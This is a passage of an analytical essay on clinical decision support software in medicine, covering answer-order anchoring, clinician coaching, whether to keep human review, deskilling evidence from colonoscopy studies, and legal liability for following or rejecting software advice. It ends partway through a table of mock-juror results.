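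Committing to an answer before seeing the software's advice protects a clinician against bad advice, but it may also make her more reluctant to give up a wrong answer of her own. This can do more harm than good when the software is usually more accurate than she is. Spitzer and colleagues cite consistent findings from research on older diagnostic software, whose suggestions helped much more when physicians received them before forming a first hypothesis.

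The order of answering also affected the model. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's supposedly independent list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the physician had answered first, and in 3% when the model had. The researchers had told the model to disregard the physician's answer, but its list still tended to match. A clinician in that position thinks she is getting an independent second opinion, but her own answer has partly shaped it. Developers can avoid this by having the model analyse the case before it receives her answer, and hiding the result until she has given it.

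Answering first also added 92 seconds a case among physicians who followed the instructions. For a doctor with 20 patients a day, that is about half an hour, or roughly three of the 11-minute consultations typical in the Kenyan trial. A hospital might reasonably ask doctors to answer first for a suspicious scan or an unexplained fever, but not for every urinary infection.

### Training and coaching

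Training also takes time, 20 hours in Qazi's earlier trial, and the evidence that it helps is weak. Neither that trial nor the one on accuracy cues had an untrained group for comparison. In Goh's first trial, physicians who used language models more than once a month gained 5 points from GPT-4, and less frequent users gained nothing. But the confidence interval for the frequent users ran from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 16.

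Penda Health's coaching had a clearer effect. In the first month of Korom's study, clinicians left a red warning unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, whether or not they could see the warnings. Penda then chose a respected colleague in each clinic to explain the program, gave clinicians weekly feedback and told each one how their rate of unresolved warnings compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the program and stayed at 40% among the others. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4.3% in the first month to 12.7% afterwards. Agweyu's trial offered no extra incentives to use the program, which may be one reason clinicians failed to act on so many sound warnings.

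This coaching taught clinicians to follow the program more often, but not to tell good warnings from bad. Only about 4% of the warnings were unsafe, so greater compliance was probably good for patients. With a worse program, the same league table would have pushed clinicians into more errors, and Penda's measure would still have recorded an improvement. To reward judgement, a hospital would have to include known false warnings and give clinicians credit for rejecting them.

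### Whether to drop review where the software is better

If software is clearly better than its reviewers and no remedy makes them selective enough, the condition implies that their review does harm. It also takes time they could spend with patients. On this view, a hospital that keeps a clinician in charge of every decision puts tradition ahead of its patients' welfare, much like a programme that still insists on two radiologists after the Swedish trial.

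One reply is that review can make patients safer even if it lowers overall accuracy, because clinicians may catch rare and serious errors. Suppose that in 10,000 recommendations a clinician rejects 300 good ones, each leading to a minor extra test, and catches 10 that would have killed or maimed someone. The argument is sound if she does catch those ten. But complacency makes that less likely, and an average score over six or 20 written cases can't show whether clinicians catch errors that occur once in a thousand. Those who defend review as a safeguard against rare errors need evidence that reviewers catch them.

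A stronger reply is that clinicians can catch errors that affect every user of the software. Suppose an update makes a dosing program recommend too much of a drug to patients with weak kidneys, and each clinician has only a 5% chance of noticing. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one of the first 100 clinicians notices is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%. One report could then protect every later patient. The condition for useful review omits this benefit because under it a caught error counts as one patient helped. The benefit depends on somebody reading the clinicians' reasons for overriding the advice, but it doesn't require a clinician to review every case, since 100 careful reviews would be enough.

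Software can also make errors that nobody has measured because it lacks facts about the patient. A program can score 92% on a written case and still have no record that a patient's cardiologist stopped her warfarin last month, or that she would rather risk another infection than take a drug that once made her ill. The trials give little idea of how often such facts matter, because the people who wrote the cases had already decided which facts to include. These gaps are a good reason to keep a clinician talking to the patient, but a weaker reason to have the clinician check a diagnosis that depends only on a scan.

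These arguments support different amounts of review for different decisions. For errors that are common or shared, a hospital could have clinicians decide a random 5% of cases before seeing the advice, and later check whether the clinician or the software was right. This would also give the hospital the data it needs to apply the condition to its own staff and software. A sample won't protect patients from rare, isolated errors. If one recommendation in 2,000 is dangerous and the hospital handles 10,000 a year, it can expect five dangerous ones, and a 5% sample would most likely include none of them.

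A hospital can choose which cases a clinician reviews by what would happen if the software were wrong. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* describes how one NHS trust in England did this with 1,230 suspicious skin lesions over three months from November 2024. For 711 of them, the patient saw a dermatologist in person, and no dermatologist checked the software's assessment separately. A dermatologist checked the assessments of the other 519, which included all 274 lesions that the service discharged without an in-person appointment. If the software classifies a harmless mole as cancer, the patient has an unnecessary appointment, but if it classifies a melanoma as harmless, the dermatologist's check may be the last chance to find it before it spreads.

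## Whether clinicians lose, fail to gain or change their skills

When a dermatologist checks software's assessment of a mole, her check protects the patient only if she can still recognise a melanoma herself. If years of using the software weaken that skill, a hospital that relies on her check is less safe than its staff believe.

A clinician who uses CDS needs to be able to do the task without the software, judge whether its output is right, and work with it, which includes giving it the facts it needs. Dr. Osei is competent in all three ways if she can choose an antibiotic for Mrs. Hale when the computers are down, notices when a suggested drug would interact with Mrs. Hale's warfarin, and remembers to mention the warfarin when she asks a language model. One of these abilities can improve while another declines. Osei might become very good at questioning a language model but gradually forget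 which drugs interact, which would make it harder for her to notice when an answer left out an interaction.

Software can change skills in several ways, and researchers need a different comparison to detect each of them.

| Change | What happens | Evidence from a test without the software |
|---|---|---|
| Deskilling | A clinician loses a skill through disuse | She does worse than she once did |
| Never-skilling | A trainee does not acquire a skill because the software performs the task | She does worse than trainees who learned without it |
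| Learning the software's mistakes | A clinician adopts its errors as her own | She repeats the errors that the software makes |
| Gaining skill | The software's output teaches her something | She does better than similar clinicians who never used it |

Practice Fusion's opioid alert may have taught physicians a mistake, since they went on prescribing more long-acting opioids after the company removed it.

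*Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology*, a 2026 survey of lung specialists, defines deskilling as a decline in clinicians' existing skills caused by less independent practice. A fall in performance is therefore not enough to establish deskilling, because clinicians may also do worse when they are tired, are seeing different patients or have stopped trying as hard.

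### Practice, attention and feedback

The simplest proposed mechanism for skill loss is less practice. In *Ontological deskilling*, Germenis (2026) reviews accounts in which clinicians who hand a task to software lose chances to repeat it, be corrected and consolidate what they have learned. There is a precedent in aviation, where pilots who rely heavily on automation become worse at flying by hand.

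Clinicians may also become complacent and pay less attention. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less over the screen when software marked growths in the bowel. In another experiment, readers of mammograms detected less when they expected help from the software.

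Software can remove feedback too. If a program marks a growth before the doctor notices it, she never learns whether she would have found it herself.

These mechanisms should work at different speeds. Unused skills should decline slowly and take time to rebuild. Attention can drop within weeks and return as soon as the clinician knows nobody else is checking. Lost feedback probably matters most to people still learning.

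### The Polish colonoscopy study

Most of the direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. The doctor who performs it, called an endoscopist, looks for and removes adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. An endoscopist's adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which she finds at least one adenoma. Endoscopists with higher rates prevent more cancers. Detection software marks suspected growths on the live video.

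Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced such software between 25 November and 14 December 2021. The centres were taking part in a randomised trial of AI in cancer screening, which assigned colonoscopies by date to be done with or without AI. The equipment switched the software on or off automatically, so the endoscopists did not choose when to use it. The study covers patients who came for diagnosis rather than screening, whose examinations used whichever setting applied that day.

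The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had been doctors for an average of 27.6 years. Budzyń and colleagues compared the colonoscopies these doctors performed without AI in the three months or so before their centres introduced the software and in the three months afterwards. The comparison left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, to give the doctors time to get used to the software, and so covered 1,443 procedures without AI.

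| Colonoscopies without AI | Before the software arrived (795) | After it arrived (648) | Change (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found at least one adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% | −6.0 points (−10.5 to −1.6) |
| Adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.54 | 0.43 | −0.11 (−0.24 to 0.01) |
| Advanced adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.062 | 0.063 | About 0 (−0.03 to 0.03) |
| Found cancer | 0.8% | 1.2% | Not significant |

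After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower in the later period. Detection fell at all four centres and for most endoscopists, though four endoscopists improved. The researchers said in The Hospitalist that the size and spread of the decline pointed to "a genuine change in behavior".

At the earlier rate, the endoscopists would have found adenomas in about 184 of the 648 later patients, but they found them in 145. The other 39 patients probably had small growths, because the number of advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, did not change. But advanced adenomas were rare, and the confidence interval includes a fall of nearly half.

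### What else could explain the fall

Random assignment by date makes it fair to compare days with and without AI in the later period. But the main result comes from a non-randomised comparison between an earlier season and the later days without AI. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, also found it unclear whether the researchers had randomised all the later patients. The paper suggests that diagnostic patients got whichever setting was in use that day.

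Men made up 45% of patients in the later period, up from 38% in the earlier one, which should have raised detection, as Budzyń and colleagues point out. But the later patients were also younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, which should have lowered it. The researchers adjusted for sex and for whether a patient was over 60, but they did not know why doctors had referred 37% of the patients.

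In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI. A heavier workload could have left the doctors tired or rushed. Budzyń and colleagues explain that Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres had room for more diagnostic patients from the waiting list. The endoscopists may therefore have been no busier than before. But the suspension is also another reason to think that the later patients were different, and Budzyń and colleagues accept that it could have affected the result.

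Johan Hulleman, who studies human reliance on AI, told Michigan Public (2025) that three months seemed "a very short period to lose a skill" that had taken 26 years to build. Budzyń and colleagues chose a short window to leave less time for other changes, and argue that the skills of such experienced doctors would not shift much in three months for reasons unrelated to the software. By the same reasoning, the software is unlikely to have destroyed those skills in three months. If the software did cause the fall, it more likely reduced doctors' attention than eroded their skills through disuse. Data on how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel could have helped to test this, but Zhou notes that the study did not include them.

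The same endoscopists also did worse with the software on, finding adenomas in 25.3% of 734 colonoscopies, compared with 28.4% before it was introduced. Zhou cites a review of 44 trials in which such software raised detection from 36.7% to 44.7%. If the Polish endoscopists had become worse only when working without the software, their detection rate with it should have been at least as high as before. Either they were searching less carefully even with the software on, or something unrelated to it had lowered detection on all days.

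Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest, based on these figures, that using AI may also have lowered unaided detection in earlier trials, which would have exaggerated the software's benefit. Zhou answers that this is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial's comparison group had used AI.

In a later exchange of letters, the researchers described their work as "hypothesis-generating" and called for rigorous trials. A trial could settle the question by randomising endoscopists instead of patients. Half would use the software for several months while the others worked without it, and then all would perform colonoscopies unaided during the same weeks. Changes in the season, the waiting list or the screening programme would affect both groups equally.

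### Later results from Norway and Japan

*Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. The main contrary result comes from Norway. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies at three clinics. Each doctor worked without the software, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which a doctor found at least one polyp (a growth) of five millimetres or more.

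| Endoscopists | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while it was on. Neither group's results after it was removed differed significantly from those before it was introduced. The inexperienced group's apparent gain almost disappeared when the researchers allowed for differences between individual doctors, because those who had started with higher detection rates performed most of the colonoscopies in the last phase. The patients in that phase were also older and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease, which may have influenced the result.

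The trial does not rule out deskilling. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. The inexperienced doctors began the last phase many months after the first, so ordinary learning over that time could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of them also performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

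Pedersen and colleagues point out that the two studies measured different things. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days and with it on others, whereas the Norwegians had lost the software altogether by the time of the final measurement. They suggest that deskilling may be temporary and disappear after the software has gone. That fits the idea that doctors search less carefully while they are used to having help. (Yuichi Mori helped to write both papers, so the disagreement is not between rival camps.)

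A Japanese hospital installed detection software in half of its endoscopy rooms and followed results from 2021 to 2023. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) analysed 4,712 colonoscopies in matched patients. In the rooms without the software, doctors who started with high detection rates improved, and those who started with low rates did not change. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this reassuring. But doctors can improve for many reasons over three years, and the study had no group of doctors who never used the software.

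*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter, points out that in the same data doctors found larger adenomas and invasive cancers significantly more often without the software. The cancer rate without it was more than double the rate with it. The letter proposes that the software distracts doctors by drawing their attention to trivial growths. The researchers matched patients but did not randomise them, so sicker patients may instead have ended up in the rooms without the software. An invasive cancer is usually harder to overlook than a small adenoma, so I would not expect distraction alone to halve the number found.

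### Trainees

Even the inexperienced doctors in Norway had performed at least 100 colonoscopies, and their average age was 41. They had learned the basic skill before they used the software, so the trial does not test never-skilling. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, a randomised trial from 2026, also found that junior endoscopists benefited from software while they were using it, but this does not show how well they would perform without it afterwards. To detect never-skilling, researchers would have to compare trainees who used the software from the beginning with trainees who did not, and test both groups without it. This evidence is also missing for residents in other specialties.

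Pedersen and colleagues cite a study in which trainees needed about 325 colonoscopies in men and 539 in women to reach an adequate detection rate. A trainee who has the software on for nine colonoscopies in ten will have done about 54 unaided by the time she reaches 539. The other 485 also count as practice in searching if she searches the bowel herself. When the software then marks a growth she has passed over, she learns of the miss when the correction can teach her most. If she waits for the marks, she practises confirming them instead of searching.

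In a letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov worry that trainees will wait for the software's marks and never learn to search systematically, as experts do. They also note that current software does not warn doctors when they leave part of the bowel out of view or withdraw the camera too quickly. A trainee could therefore respond correctly to every mark and still examine the bowel badly.

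There is little evidence that clinicians learn from using the software. Pedersen and colleagues expected the gain in detection to persist after the software was removed, but it did not. The skilled Japanese doctors may have learned something in the rooms with software that they then used in the rooms without it, but they may also have improved through ordinary practice.

Physicians still worry about losing skills. In the American Medical Association's 2026 survey, 88% were at least mildly concerned about this, and those early in their careers were more concerned than others. Vaidya reports that physicians in Doximity's survey also worried about the effect on trainees. These answers measure only concern, and "at least mildly" is a low threshold. Doctors may also misjudge their own skills, either by not noticing that their attention has slipped or by feeling rusty when they would still do well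 on a test.

### When the disease changes

A clinician could also keep all her skills and find that they no longer fit her work. Germenis argues that this is happening in precision medicine, which groups patients by their genes, molecules and predicted risk to choose treatment. Doctors learn to recognise diseases as fairly stable categories, so their training may no longer be enough when those categories change. Germenis calls this ontological deskilling, after ontology, the study of what exists.

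Molecular tests, for example, have divided breast cancer into subtypes that behave differently and respond to different drugs. After treatment for a blood cancer, a patient may be in remission by every conventional measure while a very sensitive test still detects traces of the cancer. It is then unclear whether she is ill, and her doctor has to decide whether to treat traces that no physical examination could find. Machine-learning programs can also group patients by their predicted response to a drug, without identifying a cause or symptom that the patients in each group share.

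Germenis argues that the older categories and skills remain necessary but are no longer sufficient. This stops short of the more radical argument that disease becomes something only software can see, so that no clinician can check it. That argument goes too far, because doctors can check a test without seeing what it measures. Osei can't see a potassium level, but doctors trust the test because they know what tends to happen to patients with high and low results. They can check a test for residual cancer in the same way, by following patients and counting relapses. Groups drawn by an algorithm are harder to check if developers redraw them with each update, before anyone has followed the patients for long enough.

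This may not be deskilling, since the doctor has lost nothing and medicine has always revised its categories. Germenis replies that the categories now change repeatedly, and that one patient may belong to different groups for prognosis, treatment and surveillance. Germenis would suspect this problem, rather than ordinary ignorance, only if three conditions hold: lack of practice, missing information and bad advice do not adequately explain the doctor's difficulty; the disease category has changed; and the difficulty comes mainly from the mismatch between that category and her training. Germenis does not measure how often this happens.

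The argument does raise a problem that ordinary tests of skill would miss. Osei might diagnose infections very well unaided and still be unable to tell Mrs. Hale what it means that a program has placed her in a high-risk group. Germenis proposes asking clinicians to explain why patients who once shared a diagnosis now belong to different groups, which Osei would not learn to do by turning the software off.

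### Whether a lost skill matters only when the aid is missing

If the software is nearly always available, perhaps it does not matter what a doctor can do without it. Suppose endoscopists find adenomas in 28% of patients before they get an aid, 34% when they use it, and 22% when they have become used to it and it is missing. If *m* is the share of cases in which it is missing, the overall detection rate is:

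34 × (1 − *m*) + 22 × *m* = 34 − 12*m*

This equals the original 28% when *m* is one half, so the aid helps overall if it is missing in fewer than half of cases. If it fails on two days a year, detection is about 33.9%, and the lost skill makes little difference.

In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Within 15 or 20 years, surgeons could deal with many of those complications using the new techniques, so opening the abdomen became a less important skill. For clinicians' detection skills to become less important in the same way, detection software would have to become equally good at dealing with its own errors.

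The calculation also treats the 34% as fixed, although it depends partly on the doctor. Suppose 40 of every 100 patients have an adenoma, and the aid finds half of those the doctor misses.

| Doctor's skill | Patients whose adenomas she finds herself | Patients added by the aid | Total with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 28 | 6 | 34 |
| Reduced | 22 | 9 | 31 |

The aid makes up for half the loss, so detection with it falls to 31%. The break-even point falls from one half to one third of cases. If she has also become careless with the camera, the aid will do less, because it can mark only what appears on the screen. If it found only a quarter of the adenomas she misses, total detection would be 26.5%, and patients would be worse off than before even if the aid never failed.

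The Polish figures have no break-even point, because detection with the software (25.3%) was below the original rate. The study cannot establish that the software caused the whole decline, but the result would be alarming if it had.

Detection rates also don't measure how well a doctor rejects the software's false marks. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, reports that detection software leads doctors to remove roughly 11% to 39% more growths that could not have become cancer. A doctor who can no longer tell such growths from adenomas has little choice but to remove whatever the software marks, and each removal carries some risk and expense.

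In diagnosis, the ability to judge the aid depends even more on unaided skill. If the unaided accuracy of the clinician in the earlier example fell from 80% to 60%, she could catch the aid's errors in 6% of cases instead of 8%, and could replace a correct answer with a wrong one in 36% instead of 18%. Her review would become less useful, and patients could be harmed even while the software was working normally.

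Failures are also unevenly spread across time and patients. In the Science Media Centre's collection, the computer scientist Catherine Menon gives the example of a cyberattack, which could leave every doctor in a hospital without decision support on the same day. Even when the software is running, it may perform poorly for a particular kind of patient. Pedersen and colleagues note that people with inflammatory bowel disease can have abnormalities unlike those in the images used to train the software.

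### Practice without AI

Some losses of skill are not worth preventing. In another letter about the Polish study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that clinicians may reallocate their skills. An endoscopist who no longer has to watch every frame for small growths could concentrate on viewing the whole bowel and deciding what to do about the growths she finds. They consider this safe only if hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the software is absent or wrong. They recommend scheduled work or simulation with the software off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. For trainees, Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend formal assessments and teaching on growths that are hard to recognise.

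The Polish study gives a reason to doubt that switching the software off at times is enough to preserve skill. In the later period, its endoscopists did 47% of their colonoscopies without AI, far more than most hospitals would schedule for practice. If the software did reduce their skill or attention, working without it on some days did not prevent that. They may also have needed feedback, since a doctor who misses a growth without AI usually doesn't find out.

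An endoscopist could get that feedback by inspecting each section of the bowel unaided, then looking again with the software on before moving on. She would see what she had missed, and the patient would still benefit from the software. The second look would take time, so a hospital might reserve it for trainees and, for everyone else, one or two sessions a month.

Treating some ordinary cases without the aid can be worthwhile, even though it puts those patients at a disadvantage. In the example above, a doctor who works unaided in one case in ten and keeps her full skill finds adenomas in 33.4% of patients overall. If she uses the aid every time and her skill declines, she finds them in 31%. On these figures, working unaided in some cases is worthwhile if it preserves her skill, but no trial has yet shown that it does.

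Separate audits of 100 unaided colonoscopies per endoscopist could not reliably detect a six-point fall in one doctor's detection rate. If her true rate is 28%, her result could easily be nine points higher or lower by chance. A hospital would need about 860 of her colonoscopies to reduce that margin to three points. A department can reach that number much sooner by pooling its doctors' results, but it will then know only that detection has fallen, not which doctors need more practice.

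## Who is accountable when the advice or the clinician is wrong

Suppose an endoscopist who has grown used to detection software works without it one day, searches less carefully than she once did and misses a growth that becomes cancer. She did not know her detection rate had fallen, because nobody at the hospital had measured it. It isn't obvious that she is to blame, but the patient will want an explanation and may need compensation.

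### Blame, answerability and liability

A person is morally responsible for a harm, in the sense used here, if she deserves blame for it. A clinician is professionally answerable if she has to explain her decision to the patient, her colleagues or a licensing board, and help put things right. She is legally liable if a court can order her to compensate the patient, even if an insurer or employer pays.

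Owing an explanation, deserving blame and being legally liable do not always go together. If an overnight update makes a dosing program recommend slightly too much of an antibiotic, the figure looks plausible, and the dose injures Mrs. Hale, Dr. Osei owes her an explanation and should report the error, but few people would blame Osei. Dr. Marsh, who dismisses a correct warning about warfarin without reading it, deserves some blame even if his patient never bleeds, but he is not liable without an injury. If the patient does bleed, Marsh's hospital may have to pay even though its managers did nothing wrong, because employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence.

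The endoscopist is answerable to her patient, but whether she deserves blame depends on whether she could have known that her searching had got worse. The hospital could have found out more easily, because it held the records of all her colonoscopies.

### Control without the means to check

Philosophers since Aristotle have held that people deserve blame for a harm only if they had some control over it and knew, or should have known, what they were doing. For CDS, this suggests the following argument:

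1. A clinician deserves blame for following wrong advice only if she could have rejected it and could reasonably have known that she should.
2. With some software, she can reject any recommendation but cannot tell which ones are wrong.
3. She therefore does not deserve blame for following a wrong recommendation from such software.

The second premise is true of only some products. Osei can check a dose calculator's result by hand, but not a sepsis score whose formula is secret. She can still examine the patient and notice when the score doesn't fit what she finds.

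One objection is that people can be blamed for an earlier choice that led to the error. A drunk driver may be unable to steer, but we blame him for drinking before he drove. Similarly, Osei might deserve blame for relying on a chatbot that nobody had tested, even if she could not have spotted the error. The objection works well when she chose the tool herself. If the hospital made the tool compulsory and gave her 11 minutes per patient, its managers made the earlier choice and deserve most of the blame.

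Sometimes nobody may deserve blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that the makers of learning machines cannot fully predict or control what the machines will do, so the usual grounds for holding anyone responsible may be missing. Even then, a court can make a company compensate the patient without finding it at fault, and a clinician can explain an error that was not her fault. Medical Economics (2025) describes focus groups in which 18 American and European surgeons generally accepted that final responsibility remained theirs when they used AI.

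### Crumple zones and liability sinks

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argued that a human operator in an automated system can absorb blame and so protect the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish's cases include the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. In both, public accounts focused on the operators' mistakes, although the design of the automation had helped cause them.

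Lawton and colleagues (2024) applied a similar idea to medicine in *Clinicians risk becoming "liability sinks" for artificial intelligence*. They argued that if software produces the recommendation and the clinician only checks it, she becomes liable for the software's errors without enough understanding of it or practical control over it. They also feared that she would be less able to work out with patients what they want.

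Neither label fits every clinician who makes a mistake with software. Elish's idea is about misplaced blame, so it applies only when the operator had little real control. It does not apply to Marsh, who could have read the warfarin warning in ten seconds, and blaming him does not shield the vendor.

Another reply is that the threat of a lawsuit makes doctors careful, but this helps patients only if a careful doctor can detect the error. If Osei cannot find the fault in the sepsis score however long she looks, the threat of being sued gives her a reason to avoid the score or order extra tests, while the vendor, who could fix the fault, has less reason to fix it.

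Doctors also receive authority and pay in return for this burden, and insurance usually covers the financial liability. But insurance doesn't remove the other consequences. In the United States, insurers must report malpractice payments made on a doctor's behalf to a national database that hospitals consult when hiring.

### Negligence and the standard of care

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* that patients suing for malpractice in the United States and Germany must prove much the same things: that the doctor owed them a duty of care, breached it, and thereby injured them. A doctor breaches the duty by falling below the standard of care, which is what a reasonably competent clinician would do in the circumstances. In the United States, a jury usually decides this after hearing experts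 hired by each side. German courts routinely appoint an independent medical expert, whose opinion is often decisive.

Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, analyze liability through the example of a doctor who consults an AI program about the dose of a chemotherapy drug for a woman with ovarian cancer. They distinguish eight cases, based on whether the program recommends the standard dose or a much higher one, whether its advice is right for her, and whether the doctor follows it.

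| Advice | Right for this patient? | Doctor's response | Result | Doctor liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Yes | Follows | No injury | No |
| Standard dose | Yes | Rejects | Injury | Yes |
| Standard dose | No | Follows | Injury | No |
| Standard dose | No | Rejects | No injury | No |
| Unusual dose | Yes | Follows | No injury | No |
| Unusual dose | Yes | Rejects | Injury | No |
| Unusual dose | No | Follows | Injury | Yes |
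| Unusual dose | No | Rejects | No injury | No |

The patient is injured in four cases, and the doctor is liable in the two where she gave the unusual dose. The program's advice does not affect her liability, so a doctor who gives the standard dose is not liable even if the program correctly recommended a higher dose for this patient.

According to AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, Price and colleagues concluded that the "safest" way to use medical AI, for limiting liability, was "as a confirmatory tool to support existing decision-making processes". A doctor who followed that advice would ignore the AI whenever it recommended something better than usual care, which is when it could help most.

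They expected the law to change. HealthExec quotes their prediction that courts would probably accept reliance on AI as a defence for unusual treatment "well before" holding doctors liable for rejecting its advice. MedTech Dive notes in its summary that AI might eventually become part of the standard of care. A doctor who rejected correct advice to give an unusual dose could then be liable.

The table assumes one standard treatment and one right answer. Several antibiotics are acceptable for Mrs. Hale's urinary infection, so Osei could reject a recommendation and still meet the standard. The table also fits scan reading poorly. The standard there is a careful reading, and careful radiologists miss some abnormalities, so a jury has to decide whether a particular miss was careless. If software found the abnormality, that may influence the jury's decision.

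### A weight-loss program and an order screen

Few courts have had to decide how a doctor's reliance on software affects liability. *Malpractice by a Computerized Decision-Support Tool?* (Weiss, 2018) describes a New Jersey lawsuit that came close, *Skounakis v. Sotillo*. Mrs. Skounakis died of a blocked coronary artery after Dr. Sotillo prescribed an unusual pair of drugs, phendimetrazine and liothyronine, for weight loss. Her husband sued the doctor and Dr. G's Franchising Companies, whose software had allegedly endorsed the combination.

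The husband's expert, a cardiologist, said the program fell below the standard of care because the two drugs were well known to be dangerous together. The trial court refused to consider his opinion because he was not a software expert, and dismissed the claims against both defendants. In March 2018 an appeals court reversed that decision. It reasoned that the cardiologist was judging the drugs, which he was qualified to do, and did not need to know how the program worked.

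The ruling did not decide whether anyone was liable, but under the appeals court's approach, a doctor can testify that a program's advice was bad medicine without explaining how the program works. If patients had to provide that explanation before they could challenge the advice, few could afford to sue, and perhaps nobody outside the company could explain a machine-learning model.

Weiss notes that the court did not say whether a "standard of care" applies to a program, or whether its maker should instead face a product liability claim. It also did not say how a patient could prove that the program caused the injury when only a doctor could prescribe the drugs. Weiss expects courts to hold the doctor to a duty she cannot delegate, so "the program recommended it" would be no defence. The label on liothyronine warned against using it for weight loss or with drugs like phendimetrazine, and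 Weiss asks whether the maker of a program that told the doctor to read the label could rely on the learned intermediary rule.

Software can also cause harm when the doctor's judgement was sound. In *Lowe v. Cerner* (2022), a federal appeals court allowed a claim to proceed against a maker of hospital record software. The plaintiffs alleged that the design of the ordering screen had misled clinicians about what they had ordered. A vendor in such a case cannot easily argue that the clinician made the final decision, because the complaint is that the software did not carry out that decision. This defence is stronger when the product gives advice, and it succeeded in *Sampson v. HeartWise*, the case about heart software.

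### How mock jurors judge a doctor's dose

Because there are so few rulings, researchers have asked members of the public to act as jurors. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) based an experiment on the ovarian cancer example. In March 2020, 2,000 US adults each read one of four stories. The program recommended either the standard dose of 900 mg or an unusual 4,500 mg, and the doctor either accepted the advice or gave the other dose. The treatment harmed the patient in every story. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision, so a high rating suggests a low risk of liability.

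Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with new samples of US and German adults, and with doctors from four German academic hospitals. The doctors played the part of court-appointed experts.

| Participants | Standard dose, as AI advised | Standard dose, against AI advice | Unusual dose, as AI advised | Unusual dose, against AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
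| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German doctors, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints the German doctors' highest average as 60.07, evidently a slip for 6.07.)

In the first row, following the AI's advice raised the doctor's rating by 1.22 points whichever dose she gave, and giving the standard dose raised it by 0.68 points whatever the AI advised. These jurors therefore gave the AI's advice nearly twice as much weight as standard care, although the advice has no weight in Price and colleagues' table.

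Tobia's results conflict most with that table when the advice is unusual. As Price and colleagues read existing law, a doctor who rejects such advice and gives the standard dose is not liable, but one who follows it is liable if the result is bad. Tobia's participants rated the doctor who followed the advice as slightly more reasonable than the one who rejected it. In the later samples the two ratings did not differ significantly, so rejecting the advice gave the doctor no clear protection.

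Tacconelli and colleagues present their US results as a successful replication, and the order of the ratings is the same. But following the AI raised ratings by only 0.42 points in 2023, about a third of the 2020 figure. The 2020 figures are therefore a poor guide to the size of the effect. The drop may not mean that the public has become less impressed by AI, because the researchers recruited the two samples through different survey companies.

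Replacing juries with experts might not remove the effect. The German doctors were more lenient overall, but they too gave their lowest rating to the doctor who gave the unusual dose against the program's advice. They probably had less courtroom experience than real court-appointed experts.

These results also complicate the claim that people blame the nearest human for a machine's errors. Tobia's participants judged doctors the most reasonable in the two stories where the doctor followed incorrect AI advice. They were harsher on doctors who overruled correct advice. However, participants could rate only the doctor, so the experiment does not show how they would have divided blame among the doctor, the hospital and the vendor.

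A rating of 4 also differs from a jury's verdict, because participants read one short scenario about one drug, heard no opposing experts and did not deliberate with other jurors.

### Radiologists who overrule a correct flag

In a study that Michael Bernstein and colleagues published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025, more than 1,300 members of the public judged two invented lawsuits (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025). In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in the brain, and in the other, an abnormality in the chest. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI, what the AI had found and whether participants learned how often it was wrong.

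| What participants learned about the brain bleed case | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist missed the bleed; no mention of AI | Just over 56% |
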